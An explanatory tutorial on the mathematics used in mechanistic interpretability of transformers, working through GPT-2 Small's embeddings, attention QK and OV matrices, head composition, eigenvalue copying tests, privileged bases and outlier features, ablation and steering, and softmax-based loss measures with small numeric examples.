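# Linear algebra, probability and dimensionality reduction for mechanistic interpretability

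## What a transformer computes, in vectors and matrices

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Much of the work concerns language models, which predict what comes next in a text. Most of these are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer contains large tables of numbers set during training, rather than rules a person could read, and it computes many more numbers each time it processes a text. Linear algebra describes how the tables act on the text, and probability describes the resulting prediction. Methods for compressing data, such as principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP, help researchers examine the numbers computed in between.

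GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models from 2019, is a good example. It is far weaker than current systems, but it runs on a laptop and its basic design is still in use. It is a decoder-only transformer, meaning that the computation at each position in the text uses information only from that position and earlier ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats this design as standard for today's leading models.

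### From text to vectors

The textbook chapter *Exercises* has readers run the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" through GPT-2 Small. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. "Eiffel" has no token of its own, so the prompt becomes seven tokens: "The", " E", "iff", "el", " Tower", " is" and " in". Each token's embedding vector is its row in the embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows and 768 columns.

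A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that goes 3 units right and 4 up. An embedding in GPT-2 Small is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the same arithmetic applies:

- The **norm** is the arrow's length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For (3, 4) it is √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The **dot product** of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24.
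- The **cosine** is the dot product divided by both norms, here 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).
- Two vectors are **orthogonal**, at right angles, when their dot product is 0. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is −12 + 12 = 0.

Unlike the cosine, the dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles its dot product with (4, 3) from 24 to 48, while the cosine stays at 0.96. A large dot product may therefore come from a long vector rather than a close match in direction. When one vector has length 1, the dot product is the amount of that direction in the other vector, so (3, 4) contains 3 units of the direction (1, 0).

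A 768-dimensional space can contain at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, so 50,257 token embeddings cannot all be orthogonal to one another. In *Formulation*, a set of course notes on the mathematics of transformers, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) ask their students whether this matters.

GPT-2 then adds to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. Most recent models instead bring in position inside the attention calculation, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Either way, the prompt is now a stack of seven vectors, which are the starting state of the residual stream. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, and every layer adds its output to it.

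### What the layers add

GPT-2 Small has twelve layers. Each contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), and the update at each layer is two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Most of the computation in both blocks consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, but it is more useful to think of it as a linear map, a rule that turns one vector into another. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. For example, the 2 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1) turns the vector (3, 4) into a vector of three numbers. We multiply the first row by 3 and the second by 4, then add the results: (3, 0, 6) + (0, 4, −4) = (3, 4, 2).

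Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, so the transpose of this one is 3 × 2, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). Transposes cause a lot of confusion because some interpretability papers write activations as rows and multiply by the matrix on the right, while others write them as columns and multiply by the matrix on the left. Every matrix in one convention is the transpose of its counterpart in the other. Loftus and colleagues warn that mathematicians find the row convention hard to read, though most code uses it.

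The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second row is twice the first, so every output is a multiple of (1, 2) and the rank is 1. For example, the matrix sends (3, 4) to (11, 22).

**Attention.** Each attention block in GPT-2 Small has twelve heads, which work side by side. For the last token, " in", one head goes through these steps:

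1. It multiplies the vector at " in" by a 768 × 64 query matrix, which gives a query of 64 numbers.
2. It multiplies the vector at each of the seven positions by a 768 × 64 key matrix, which gives seven keys.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by √64 = 8, which gives seven scores.
4. The softmax function turns the seven scores into seven positive shares that add up to 1.
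5. It multiplies each position's vector by a 768 × 64 value matrix and adds up the results in those shares. If " Tower" had a share of 0.75 and " in" had 0.25, with values (4, 0) and (0, 8), the sum would be (3, 2).
6. A 64 × 768 output matrix carries the sum back to 768 numbers, and the model adds these to the residual stream at " in".

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. Without it, the prediction after " in" could depend only on the word "in" and its position.

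Published code usually handles all twelve heads at once. It joins their 64-number sums end to end into one vector of 768 and multiplies that by a single 768 × 768 matrix. This matrix is the twelve 64 × 768 output matrices stacked on top of each other, so the result is the same as multiplying each head's sum by its own matrix and adding the twelve results. A set of exercises on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, has learners describe one head at a time because the joined version, though faster to run, is harder to reason about.

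Researchers often multiply a head's query matrix by the transpose of its key matrix to get its QK matrix, and its value matrix by its output matrix to get its OV matrix. Both products are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, because the two matrices in each product share an inner dimension of 64.

**The MLP** works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, taking 3,072 dot products, one with each column. Each result passes through GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero (3 becomes 2.996, −3 becomes −0.004). The results are the activations of 3,072 neurons. The MLP then multiplies each neuron's row of a 3,072 × 768 matrix by that neuron's activation, and adds the sum of the scaled rows to the residual stream. Without GELU, the two matrices could be replaced by a single 768 × 768 matrix,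 because two linear maps in sequence make another linear map.

Checking shapes is also an easy way to catch mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a neuron's input pattern as a row of the first MLP matrix, but according to their own table of shapes, a row of that matrix has one entry per neuron (3,072 in GPT-2 Small), so its dot product with a 768-entry vector is undefined. The input pattern has to be a column, as Loftus and colleagues have it. Zhang and colleagues probably mixed the two conventions, since "row" would be right in the column convention.

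After twelve layers, the vector at " in" is the sum of 158 vectors: the token embedding, the position vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (ignoring some constant offsets learned in training). Much of mechanistic interpretability relies on this sum, because it lets researchers ask what each term contributes to the prediction.

### From the last vector to a prediction

The unembedding matrix, of shape 768 × 50,257, turns the final vector at " in" into 50,257 logits, one score for each possible next token. In GPT-2 the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so the logit of " Paris" is the dot product of the final vector with the embedding of " Paris". The model computes logits at all seven positions, but only those at " in" predict the token that follows the prompt.

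Softmax then turns the logits into a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. In an example from an MIT textbook chapter, a first-year college student is 17 with probability 0.2, 18 with probability 0.5 and 19 with probability 0.3. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the ages weighted by their probabilities, 3.4 + 9 + 5.7 = 18.1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, again weighted by probability, and comes to 0.49. Its square root, 0.7, is the standard deviation.

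Mean and variance come into interpretability mainly through activations, since tokens are not numbers and can't be averaged. GPT-2 itself computes both in layer normalisation, which it applies before every attention block, every MLP and the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's 768 entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. For the short vector (1, 3, 5), the mean is 3 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.67, so the result is roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The model then applies a learned scale and shift.

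Zhang and colleagues leave this step out of their equations for simplicity. Loftus and colleagues justify ignoring it, at least while building intuition, by noting that the learned scale and shift can be folded into the next matrix. The division cannot, because the divisor depends on the vector. The 158 terms therefore contribute separately to the logits only if the divisor for that prompt is held constant.

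### Weights, activations and the data matrix

Everything so far falls into two groups. Weights are the numbers that training fixed, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes for one particular input. For the seven-token prompt, GPT-2 Small has these shapes:

| Object | Kind | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | weights | 50,257 × 768 |
| Position vectors | weights | 1,024 × 768 |
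| Residual stream, at one layer | activations | 7 × 768 |
| Query, key and value matrices, per head | weights | 768 × 64 each |
| Attention shares, per head | activations | 7 × 7 |
| Output matrix, per head | weights | 64 × 768 |
| First MLP matrix, per layer | weights | 768 × 3,072 |
| Neurons, per layer | activations | 7 × 3,072 |
| Second MLP matrix, per layer | weights | 3,072 × 768 |
| Unembedding matrix | weights | 768 × 50,257 |
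| Logits | activations | 7 × 50,257 |

A longer prompt would change every 7 in the table and nothing else.

Weights can be studied without any input text, because a head's matrices alone determine which directions it can take in from the residual stream and which it can add to. Studying activations requires choosing texts, and the findings may depend on the choice. The usual procedure is to run many texts through the model, save the vector at the same place each time, and stack the n saved vectors of dimension d as the rows of an n × d data matrix. For example, saving the residual stream at the last token after layer 6 for a thousand prompts gives a 1,000 × 768 matrix. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens software library, starts its analysis of GPT-2 Small by saving all the activations from a run.

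A toy data matrix with rows (1, 2), (3, 2) and (5, 5) has n = 3 rows and d = 2 columns. The mean of its rows is (3, 3), and the variances of its columns are about 2.67 and 2. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all start from a matrix like this one. The rank of such a matrix is at most the smaller of n and d, so a hundred 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small span a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, however varied the texts.

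The columns of a data matrix depend on a choice of basis. A basis is a set of vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space in exactly one way. In the standard basis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4. In the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same vector has coordinates 3.5 and −0.5. A pattern in single coordinates may therefore reflect the basis more than the model.

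An experiment by Dar, Geva and colleagues, described by Loftus and colleagues, shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. They took two separately trained copies of BERT, an older Google language model, and tried to match their layers by correlating the weights. With the raw weights, the matching looked random. But the layers lined up once they multiplied each model's weights by its own embedding matrix, which re-expresses the weights as scores over the vocabulary that both models share. The raw weights had hidden the similarity because the two models used different coordinates.

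### What the study guides ask for

*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Neel Nanda and Jess Smith, lists the core linear algebra as basis, change of basis, the idea that a vector space need not have a natural basis, and the matrix as a linear map. It lists singular value decomposition (SVD, which splits a matrix into separate stretches along orthogonal directions), orthogonal matrices and eigenvalues as a bonus. The probability topics are expected value, standard deviation, normal distributions, random variables, log likelihood, the central limit theorem and "maximum value estimators", presumably a slip for maximum likelihood estimators. It also includes gradients and the chain rule from calculus.

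Nanda's follow-up guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, refers readers to that list but warns that people easily overestimate how much of it they need. It advises them to move on when in doubt, come back when they find they are missing something, and spend at least a third of their time writing code. But it says learners should know what every parameter and activation in a transformer is and how they fit together.

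ARENA, a London bootcamp that trains engineers for AI safety work, asks applicants for some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and sends those it accepts preparatory exercises that include linear algebra. HDU CS Wiki's *核心概念 / 知识* ("core concepts and knowledge"), a Chinese adaptation of the ARENA course, gives a more detailed list. It requires bases and linear maps, as well as four topics that Nanda and Smith don't mention: rank, trace, determinant and transpose. It also recommends entropy and KL divergence, two measures from information theory that Nanda and Smith don't list either.

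Both detailed lists make SVD and eigenvalues optional, which seems right for a first week but too lenient after that. The HDU CS Wiki itself notes that transformers are full of large, low-rank matrices and that SVD is a tool for analysing them. Neither list includes PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, although published papers often use them.

| Tool | Question about the model |
|---|---|
| Dot product | How much of a given direction does this activation contain? |
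| Norm | How large is this activation, or one layer's addition to it? |
| Cosine | Do two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths? |
| Rank | How many independent directions can this head pass on? |
| Change of basis | Does a pattern survive a different choice of coordinates? |
| Eigenvalues | Which directions does this matrix only stretch, shrink or flip? |
| SVD | Which inputs does this matrix amplify most, and what does it turn them into? |
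| Softmax and probability | How likely is each next token, according to the model? |
| Mean and variance | Where do the activations centre, and how far do they spread? |
| PCA | Along which few directions do the activations vary most? |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Which activations are close neighbours? |

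## Subspaces, projections and eigenvalues inside the model

In GPT-2 Small, the final vector at each position is a sum of 158 terms, and each layer takes a shorter version of the same sum as input. The input to the eighth layer, for example, is the token embedding and position vector plus the outputs of the first seven layers. Because matrices are linear maps, the eighth layer's matrices act on each of those terms separately. Researchers can therefore use the weights alone to work out how one layer feeds a much later one.

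### Virtual weights

Suppose the 3,072 neuron activations of an early MLP form the vector a. The MLP adds a W_out to the residual stream, and a later MLP multiplies the stream by its own input matrix, W_in. The early MLP's contribution to the later neurons is

(a W_out) W_in = a (W_out W_in)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the product W_out W_in the virtual weights between the two layers. Each entry of this 3,072 × 3,072 matrix is the dot product of the vector an early neuron adds to the stream per unit of activation and the input pattern of a later neuron. If the early neuron adds (1, 2, 0) and the later neuron's input pattern is (3, −1, 5), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. An activation of 4 in the early neuron then raises the later neuron's input by 4, before any normalisation.

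Virtual weights describe only the direct route. Layers in between can pass on the same information in another form, or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancelling in some MLP neurons whose output patterns point almost opposite to their input patterns, so that the neurons subtract what they respond to.

Layers that use different subspaces don't affect each other directly. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, and each head in GPT-2 Small can add only vectors from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, enough for only 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of that size, but the model has 144 heads. MLPs also write to the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some subspaces must therefore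 overlap if the layers use most of their capacity.

### The two matrices of an attention head

The same regrouping simplifies an attention head. Write x_i for the vector at the position that is attending and x_j for the vector at a position it might attend to. Leaving out the division by 8, the attention score is

(x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ

where ᵀ marks a transpose. If the head gives position j all its attention, it adds x_j (W_V W_O) to the stream at position i. The products in brackets are the QK matrix and the OV matrix. (Elhage and colleagues use the column convention, so their OV matrix is W_O W_V.) A real implementation would never multiply these out, because two 768 × 64 matrices are much cheaper to use than one 768 × 768 matrix.

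The formula no longer contains the queries and keys themselves, because their individual numbers are arbitrary. We could multiply W_Q by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse, without changing the QK matrix or the scores. Models with rotary position encoding, such as the Llama family, however, insert a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two positions, so a head has a different QK matrix for each distance.

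A toy head with three-dimensional activations and a head dimension of 1 shows why the OV matrix's rank is at most the head dimension. Let W_V be the column (1, 2, 0) and W_O the row (0, 1, 1). The OV matrix is then the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0). W_V maps the vector (3, 1, 4) to the single number 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and W_O maps that number to the output (0, 5, 5). Every output is a multiple of (0, 1, 1), so the rank is 1. The head sends any vector orthogonal to (1, 2, 0), such as (2, −1, 7), to zero. In GPT-2 Small, an OV matrix has rank at most 64, so each head sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. Singular value decomposition, covered later, finds the directions a head transmits most strongly.

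Splitting a head this way separates where it attends from what it copies. Again ignoring normalisation, the logits of an attention-only model (one without MLPs) are a linear function of the input tokens when the attention shares are held fixed. The split also explains some odd mistakes. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head in a one-layer model can't raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head links all three words.

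### Measuring how strongly two heads compose

An earlier head's output can alter a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Their score for V-composition is

‖OV₁ OV₂‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖OV₂‖)

where OV₁ belongs to the earlier head, OV₂ to the later one, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, the later head's QK matrix replaces OV₂, and for K-composition the transpose of that matrix does.

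When both heads have rank 1, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction the earlier head adds and the direction the later head responds to. If the earlier head adds multiples of (0, 1, 1) and the later head responds only to (0, 1, 0), the score is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If the later head responds only to (1, 0, 0), the score is 0.

Real scores are much smaller. Randomly oriented matrices in 768 dimensions score about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, so a score of 0.1 is nearly three times the chance level. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In a two-layer attention-only model, they found that most pairs of heads scored below random. The clear exception was K-composition between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and several second-layer induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current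 token and copies whatever followed it, so at a second "Harry" it predicts "Potter". It can find the right place because the previous-token head has recorded, in the vector at "Potter", that the token before was "Harry".

The published scores contained a mistake, which the team later corrected. When AB and BA both exist, they have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the team's software used this fact as a shortcut to save time. But it also applied the shortcut to Frobenius norms, which can differ between AB and BA. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is all zeros while BA has norm 1. The corrected diagram keeps the main result but shows more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

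A high score is only a reason to look closer. It depends only on the weights, so it doesn't show whether ordinary text ever produces much activation along the shared directions.

### Eigenvalues and the copying test

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a non-zero vector v that M only rescales, so that vM = λv. The number λ is its eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

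Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect heads that copy tokens. They put the embedding matrix in front of a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix behind it:

W_E (W_V W_O) W_U

For GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, this matrix would have 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns. Each entry measures how much full attention to one token raises the logit of the same or another token. Suppose the vocabulary has only "cat" and "dog", and the matrix is the 2×2 matrix above. Attending to either word raises that word's logit by 2 and the other's by 1, so the head copies. A head whose matrix has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) raises only the other word's logit, and its eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

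Positive eigenvalues suggest copying because each eigenvector is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix. The mix usually also has negative weights, so it acts more like two opposing groups of tokens. For example, attending to plural nouns might raise the logits of plural nouns and lower those of singular ones. The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which are the effects of each token on its own logit. If this sum is positive, attending to a token raises its own logit on average.

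The giant matrix has rank at most 64, so at most 64 of its eigenvalues are non-zero. The AB/BA shortcut is valid here, so we can compute them from the 64 × 64 matrix W_O W_U W_E W_V without building the giant matrix. A common summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and about 0 if the positive and negative ones cancel out.

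Random matrices with normally distributed entries have, on average, as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. This result doesn't strictly apply to the token-to-token matrix, which is a product of several matrices, but Elhage and colleagues found much the same pattern in their untrained models. In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as copying. They reached the same judgement by reading through the largest matrix entries.

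They also warn against treating the test as proof, because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to "cat" now *lowers* the logit of "cat" by 1. The eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0.98, and "cat" is a large multiple of one minus a large multiple of the other. The positive eigenvalues still guarantee a positive diagonal sum (−1 + 4 = 3), but not that each token copies itself. Checking the diagonal directly is also sensible, as is counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit.

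The test proved more useful on induction heads. If the previous-token explanation is right, an induction head should match tokens through its QK matrix and copy them through its OV matrix, so the eigenvalues of both token-to-token matrices should be positive. In the two-layer model, they were overwhelmingly positive for every induction head. These heads had been identified by their composition scores, but a large composition score does not make eigenvalues positive, so the explanation could have failed this test.

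### Rotating the residual stream

None of these results depends on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Take any orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (or reflects) vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Replace every residual vector x by xR, every matrix W that adds to the stream by WR, and every matrix W that takes input from it by RᵀW. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing,

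(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

and every query, neuron and logit comes out the same as before.

For example, let R have rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). It turns the activation (3, 4) into (5, 0). A neuron with input pattern (1, 2) received 3 + 8 = 11 from the original activation. Rotating the pattern as well gives (2.2, 0.4), and its dot product with (5, 0) is also 11. The activation was spread over two coordinates and now lies entirely in the first, but the model behaves identically.

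The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favors aligning features with individual coordinates. Queries, keys and values don't have one either. MLP neurons do, because GELU acts on each neuron separately, so applying it in a rotated basis would give a different result.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument on a 200-million-parameter model by multiplying a random rotation into every matrix that read from or wrote to the stream. The test loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed at about 3.02.

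### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

The same 2023 paper tries to explain Tim Dettmers's observation that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the choice of coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature would normally spread over many of them. Yet in a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had values beyond ±6 on a test batch.

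To avoid relying on a cutoff, the paper measures kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a vector made up of randomly oriented features should have the same kurtosis on average. A vector with 99 entries of ±1 and one entry of 10 has a kurtosis of about 25. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

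Elhage and colleagues then found evidence against two explanations. Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't. Limited numerical precision also seemed unlikely, because models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

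Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to it). For a gradient of (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4), but Adam's first step is along (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates above, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Rotating the coordinates therefore changes Adam's path but not that of plain gradient descent.

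Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many training steps. They called this result conclusive. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports them, reporting fewer outliers when Adam-type methods run in rotated coordinates.

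Later experiments suggest that Adam is one of several causes. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models with various optimisers, including OrthoAdam, their version of Adam that works in randomly rotated coordinates. All the models below used a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Kurtosis |
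|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scale for all coordinates | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | one scale for all coordinates | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | one scale for all coordinates | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale for all coordinates | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale per coordinate | 380.9 |

Restoring the ordinary softmax also returned the kurtosis to 323, even with OrthoAdam and a single scale. As the 2023 paper found, changing the normalisation doesn't remove the outliers in models trained with Adam. Ordinary normalisation can still bring them back when OrthoAdam replaces Adam.

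*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 1.4-billion-parameter models. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon, an optimiser that rescales whole matrices rather than single entries (the embeddings still used Adam). It fell to 0.04 only when the researchers also used a single normalisation scale and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings. The outlier-free model predicted text about as well as the others, so good performance doesn't require outliers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a variant of Muon. Recent models may therefore not all have the same outliers as GPT-2, which is a reason to measure a new model's kurtosis before studying it.

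### What normalisation does to subspaces

Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean from every entry of a vector, which removes the vector's projection onto the all-ones direction. The projection of a vector x onto a direction v of length 1 is (x·v)v, the part of x that lies along v. For x = (1, 3, 5), the all-ones direction is v = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the projection is (3, 3, 3), and the remainder is (−2, 0, 2). Layer normalisation then divides the remainder by the standard deviation, which here shortens it to length √3. In d dimensions, every non-zero remainder ends up with length √d, on a sphere in the subspace orthogonal to the all-ones direction.

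RMSNorm, which Llama and many other recent models use, rescales the vector without the projection. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For (1, 3, 5) that is √(35/3) ≈ 3.42, so the result is (0.29, 0.88, 1.46), which also has length √3.

The rescaling complicates claims that a head uses only one subspace. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes a token's position and the other two encode its type. The activations (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) have the same position value but different types. Their lengths are 5 and 13, so normalising them to length 1 changes the position value to 0.6 in the first and about 0.23 in the second. The token's type therefore affects even a head that uses only the first coordinate.

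*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) proves that subspaces avoid this interference only if they are orthogonal and each one's part of the activation has a constant length. Otherwise, the interference can change where a head attends. Rescaling a query multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so the same position still scores highest. But each key is rescaled by its own factor, which can change the order. If two positions score 10 and 9.5, scaling up the second position's key by 10% raises its score to 10.45, above the first. (The paper's formula for removing the mean omits a division by the number of dimensions, apparently a misprint.)

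It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Menary and colleagues trained models to add numbers. When they artificially changed the lengths of the vectors by up to 10%, attention jumped to a different token about 1% of the time. They did not observe this happening naturally, and a well-trained model probably learns to limit it on familiar inputs. Subspaces in a normalised model are therefore best treated as nearly independent, though this is less certain when the inputs are unusual.

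### Removing and adding a direction

Suppose a researcher suspects that a direction v represents some feature, such as whether a text is in French. The two basic interventions are to remove v from the activations or to add more of it.

Take x = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The dot product x·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so x contains 2 units of v.

- **Removing** v, also called ablating it, gives x − (x·v)v = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The dot product of the result with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
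- **Adding** 5 units of v, also called steering, gives x + 5v = (2, 1, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 3). The dot product with v is now 3 + 4 = 7.

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, while ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v. Ablation is also a linear map, so a researcher can build it into the weights by removing the component along v from the output of every matrix that adds to the residual stream.

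The formula for ablation requires v to have length 1. If v is (3, 4, 0) instead, the dot product is 10 and the formula gives (−28, −39, 3), which is wrong. Removing several directions at once also requires them to be orthogonal. Subtracting the projections of x onto both (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (−1.2, −0.6, 3), because the two directions overlap and the formula subtracts the shared part twice. Replacing the pair with the orthogonal directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) before subtracting gives the correct answer, (0, 0, 3).

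Overlap also causes side effects. If a second feature has the direction (1, 0, 0), removing v shortens that vector from length 1 to 0.8, so the ablation unintentionally weakens the second feature.

Normalisation adds another side effect. Removing v from x shortens it from √14 to √10, so the next normalisation divides by a smaller number, and the third coordinate comes out 18% larger even though the intervention didn't change it. Steering instead lengthens x to √59, which cuts the normalised third coordinate by about half. A strong steering vector may therefore change the output partly by shrinking the other normalised components.

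Setting a direction to zero can also be the wrong comparison, because zero may be a value that never occurs in the model. Mean ablation instead replaces the amount of v in each activation with its average over many texts. If the average here is 1.5, the result is (0.8, −0.6, 3) + 1.5v = (1.7, 0.6, 3). *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) compares the two methods on one of the outlier coordinates in a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 15.66 on language modelling (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Deleting the coordinate from the input to the attention layers raised perplexity to 448.70, but replacing it with its average raised it only to 16.89. The model therefore depended heavily on the coordinate having roughly its usual value, while its variation from token to token mattered very little.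 Even if different training could have avoided the outliers, a model that has them may not work once they are deleted.

Later layers can undo an intervention. In a 2026 post, *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, Guda rotated activations within a small subspace at one early layer, which scrambles the subspace without changing the activation's length. The affected part turned by more than 90 degrees, but in most of the models it was back within about a degree of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. This is one person's unreviewed result, but it suggests that a single early ablation with no visible effect is weak evidence that a direction is unimportant. Repeating the intervention at later layers leaves fewer layers that can undo it.

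## Softmax, cross-entropy and KL divergence at the output

Removing or adding a direction changes all 50,257 logits at once, and researchers can measure the change in the prediction in several ways. Which parts of a model appear to matter can depend on the measure used. All of these measures start from the logits and the softmax function.

Suppose the vocabulary contained only " Paris", " Rome" and " London", and that after "The Eiffel Tower is in" their logits were 5, 3 and 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

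p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The three exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so a single logit means little without the others. For example, logits of 105, 103 and 101 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 1, because every exponential is e^100 times larger and that factor cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

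### Loss, entropy and KL divergence

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. For " Paris" it is ln 0.867 ≈ −0.143. The other quantities build on it:

- The **cross-entropy loss** on one token is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. It is 0.143 if that was " Paris", 2.143 if it was " Rome" and 4.143 if it was " London". The unit is the nat, or the bit for logarithms to base 2 (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).
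- The **entropy** of a distribution p is −Σ p_i ln p_i, the loss a model should expect if its own probabilities are right. Here it is 0.441 nats. It would be 0 for a certain prediction and ln 3 ≈ 1.099 for three equally likely tokens.
- The **cross-entropy** of two distributions, −Σ p_i ln q_i, is the expected loss when tokens follow p but the model predicts q. The training loss is the case where p gives the actual next token a probability of 1.
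- The **KL divergence** from p to q is Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i), the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p. It is the extra loss from predicting q when p is right.

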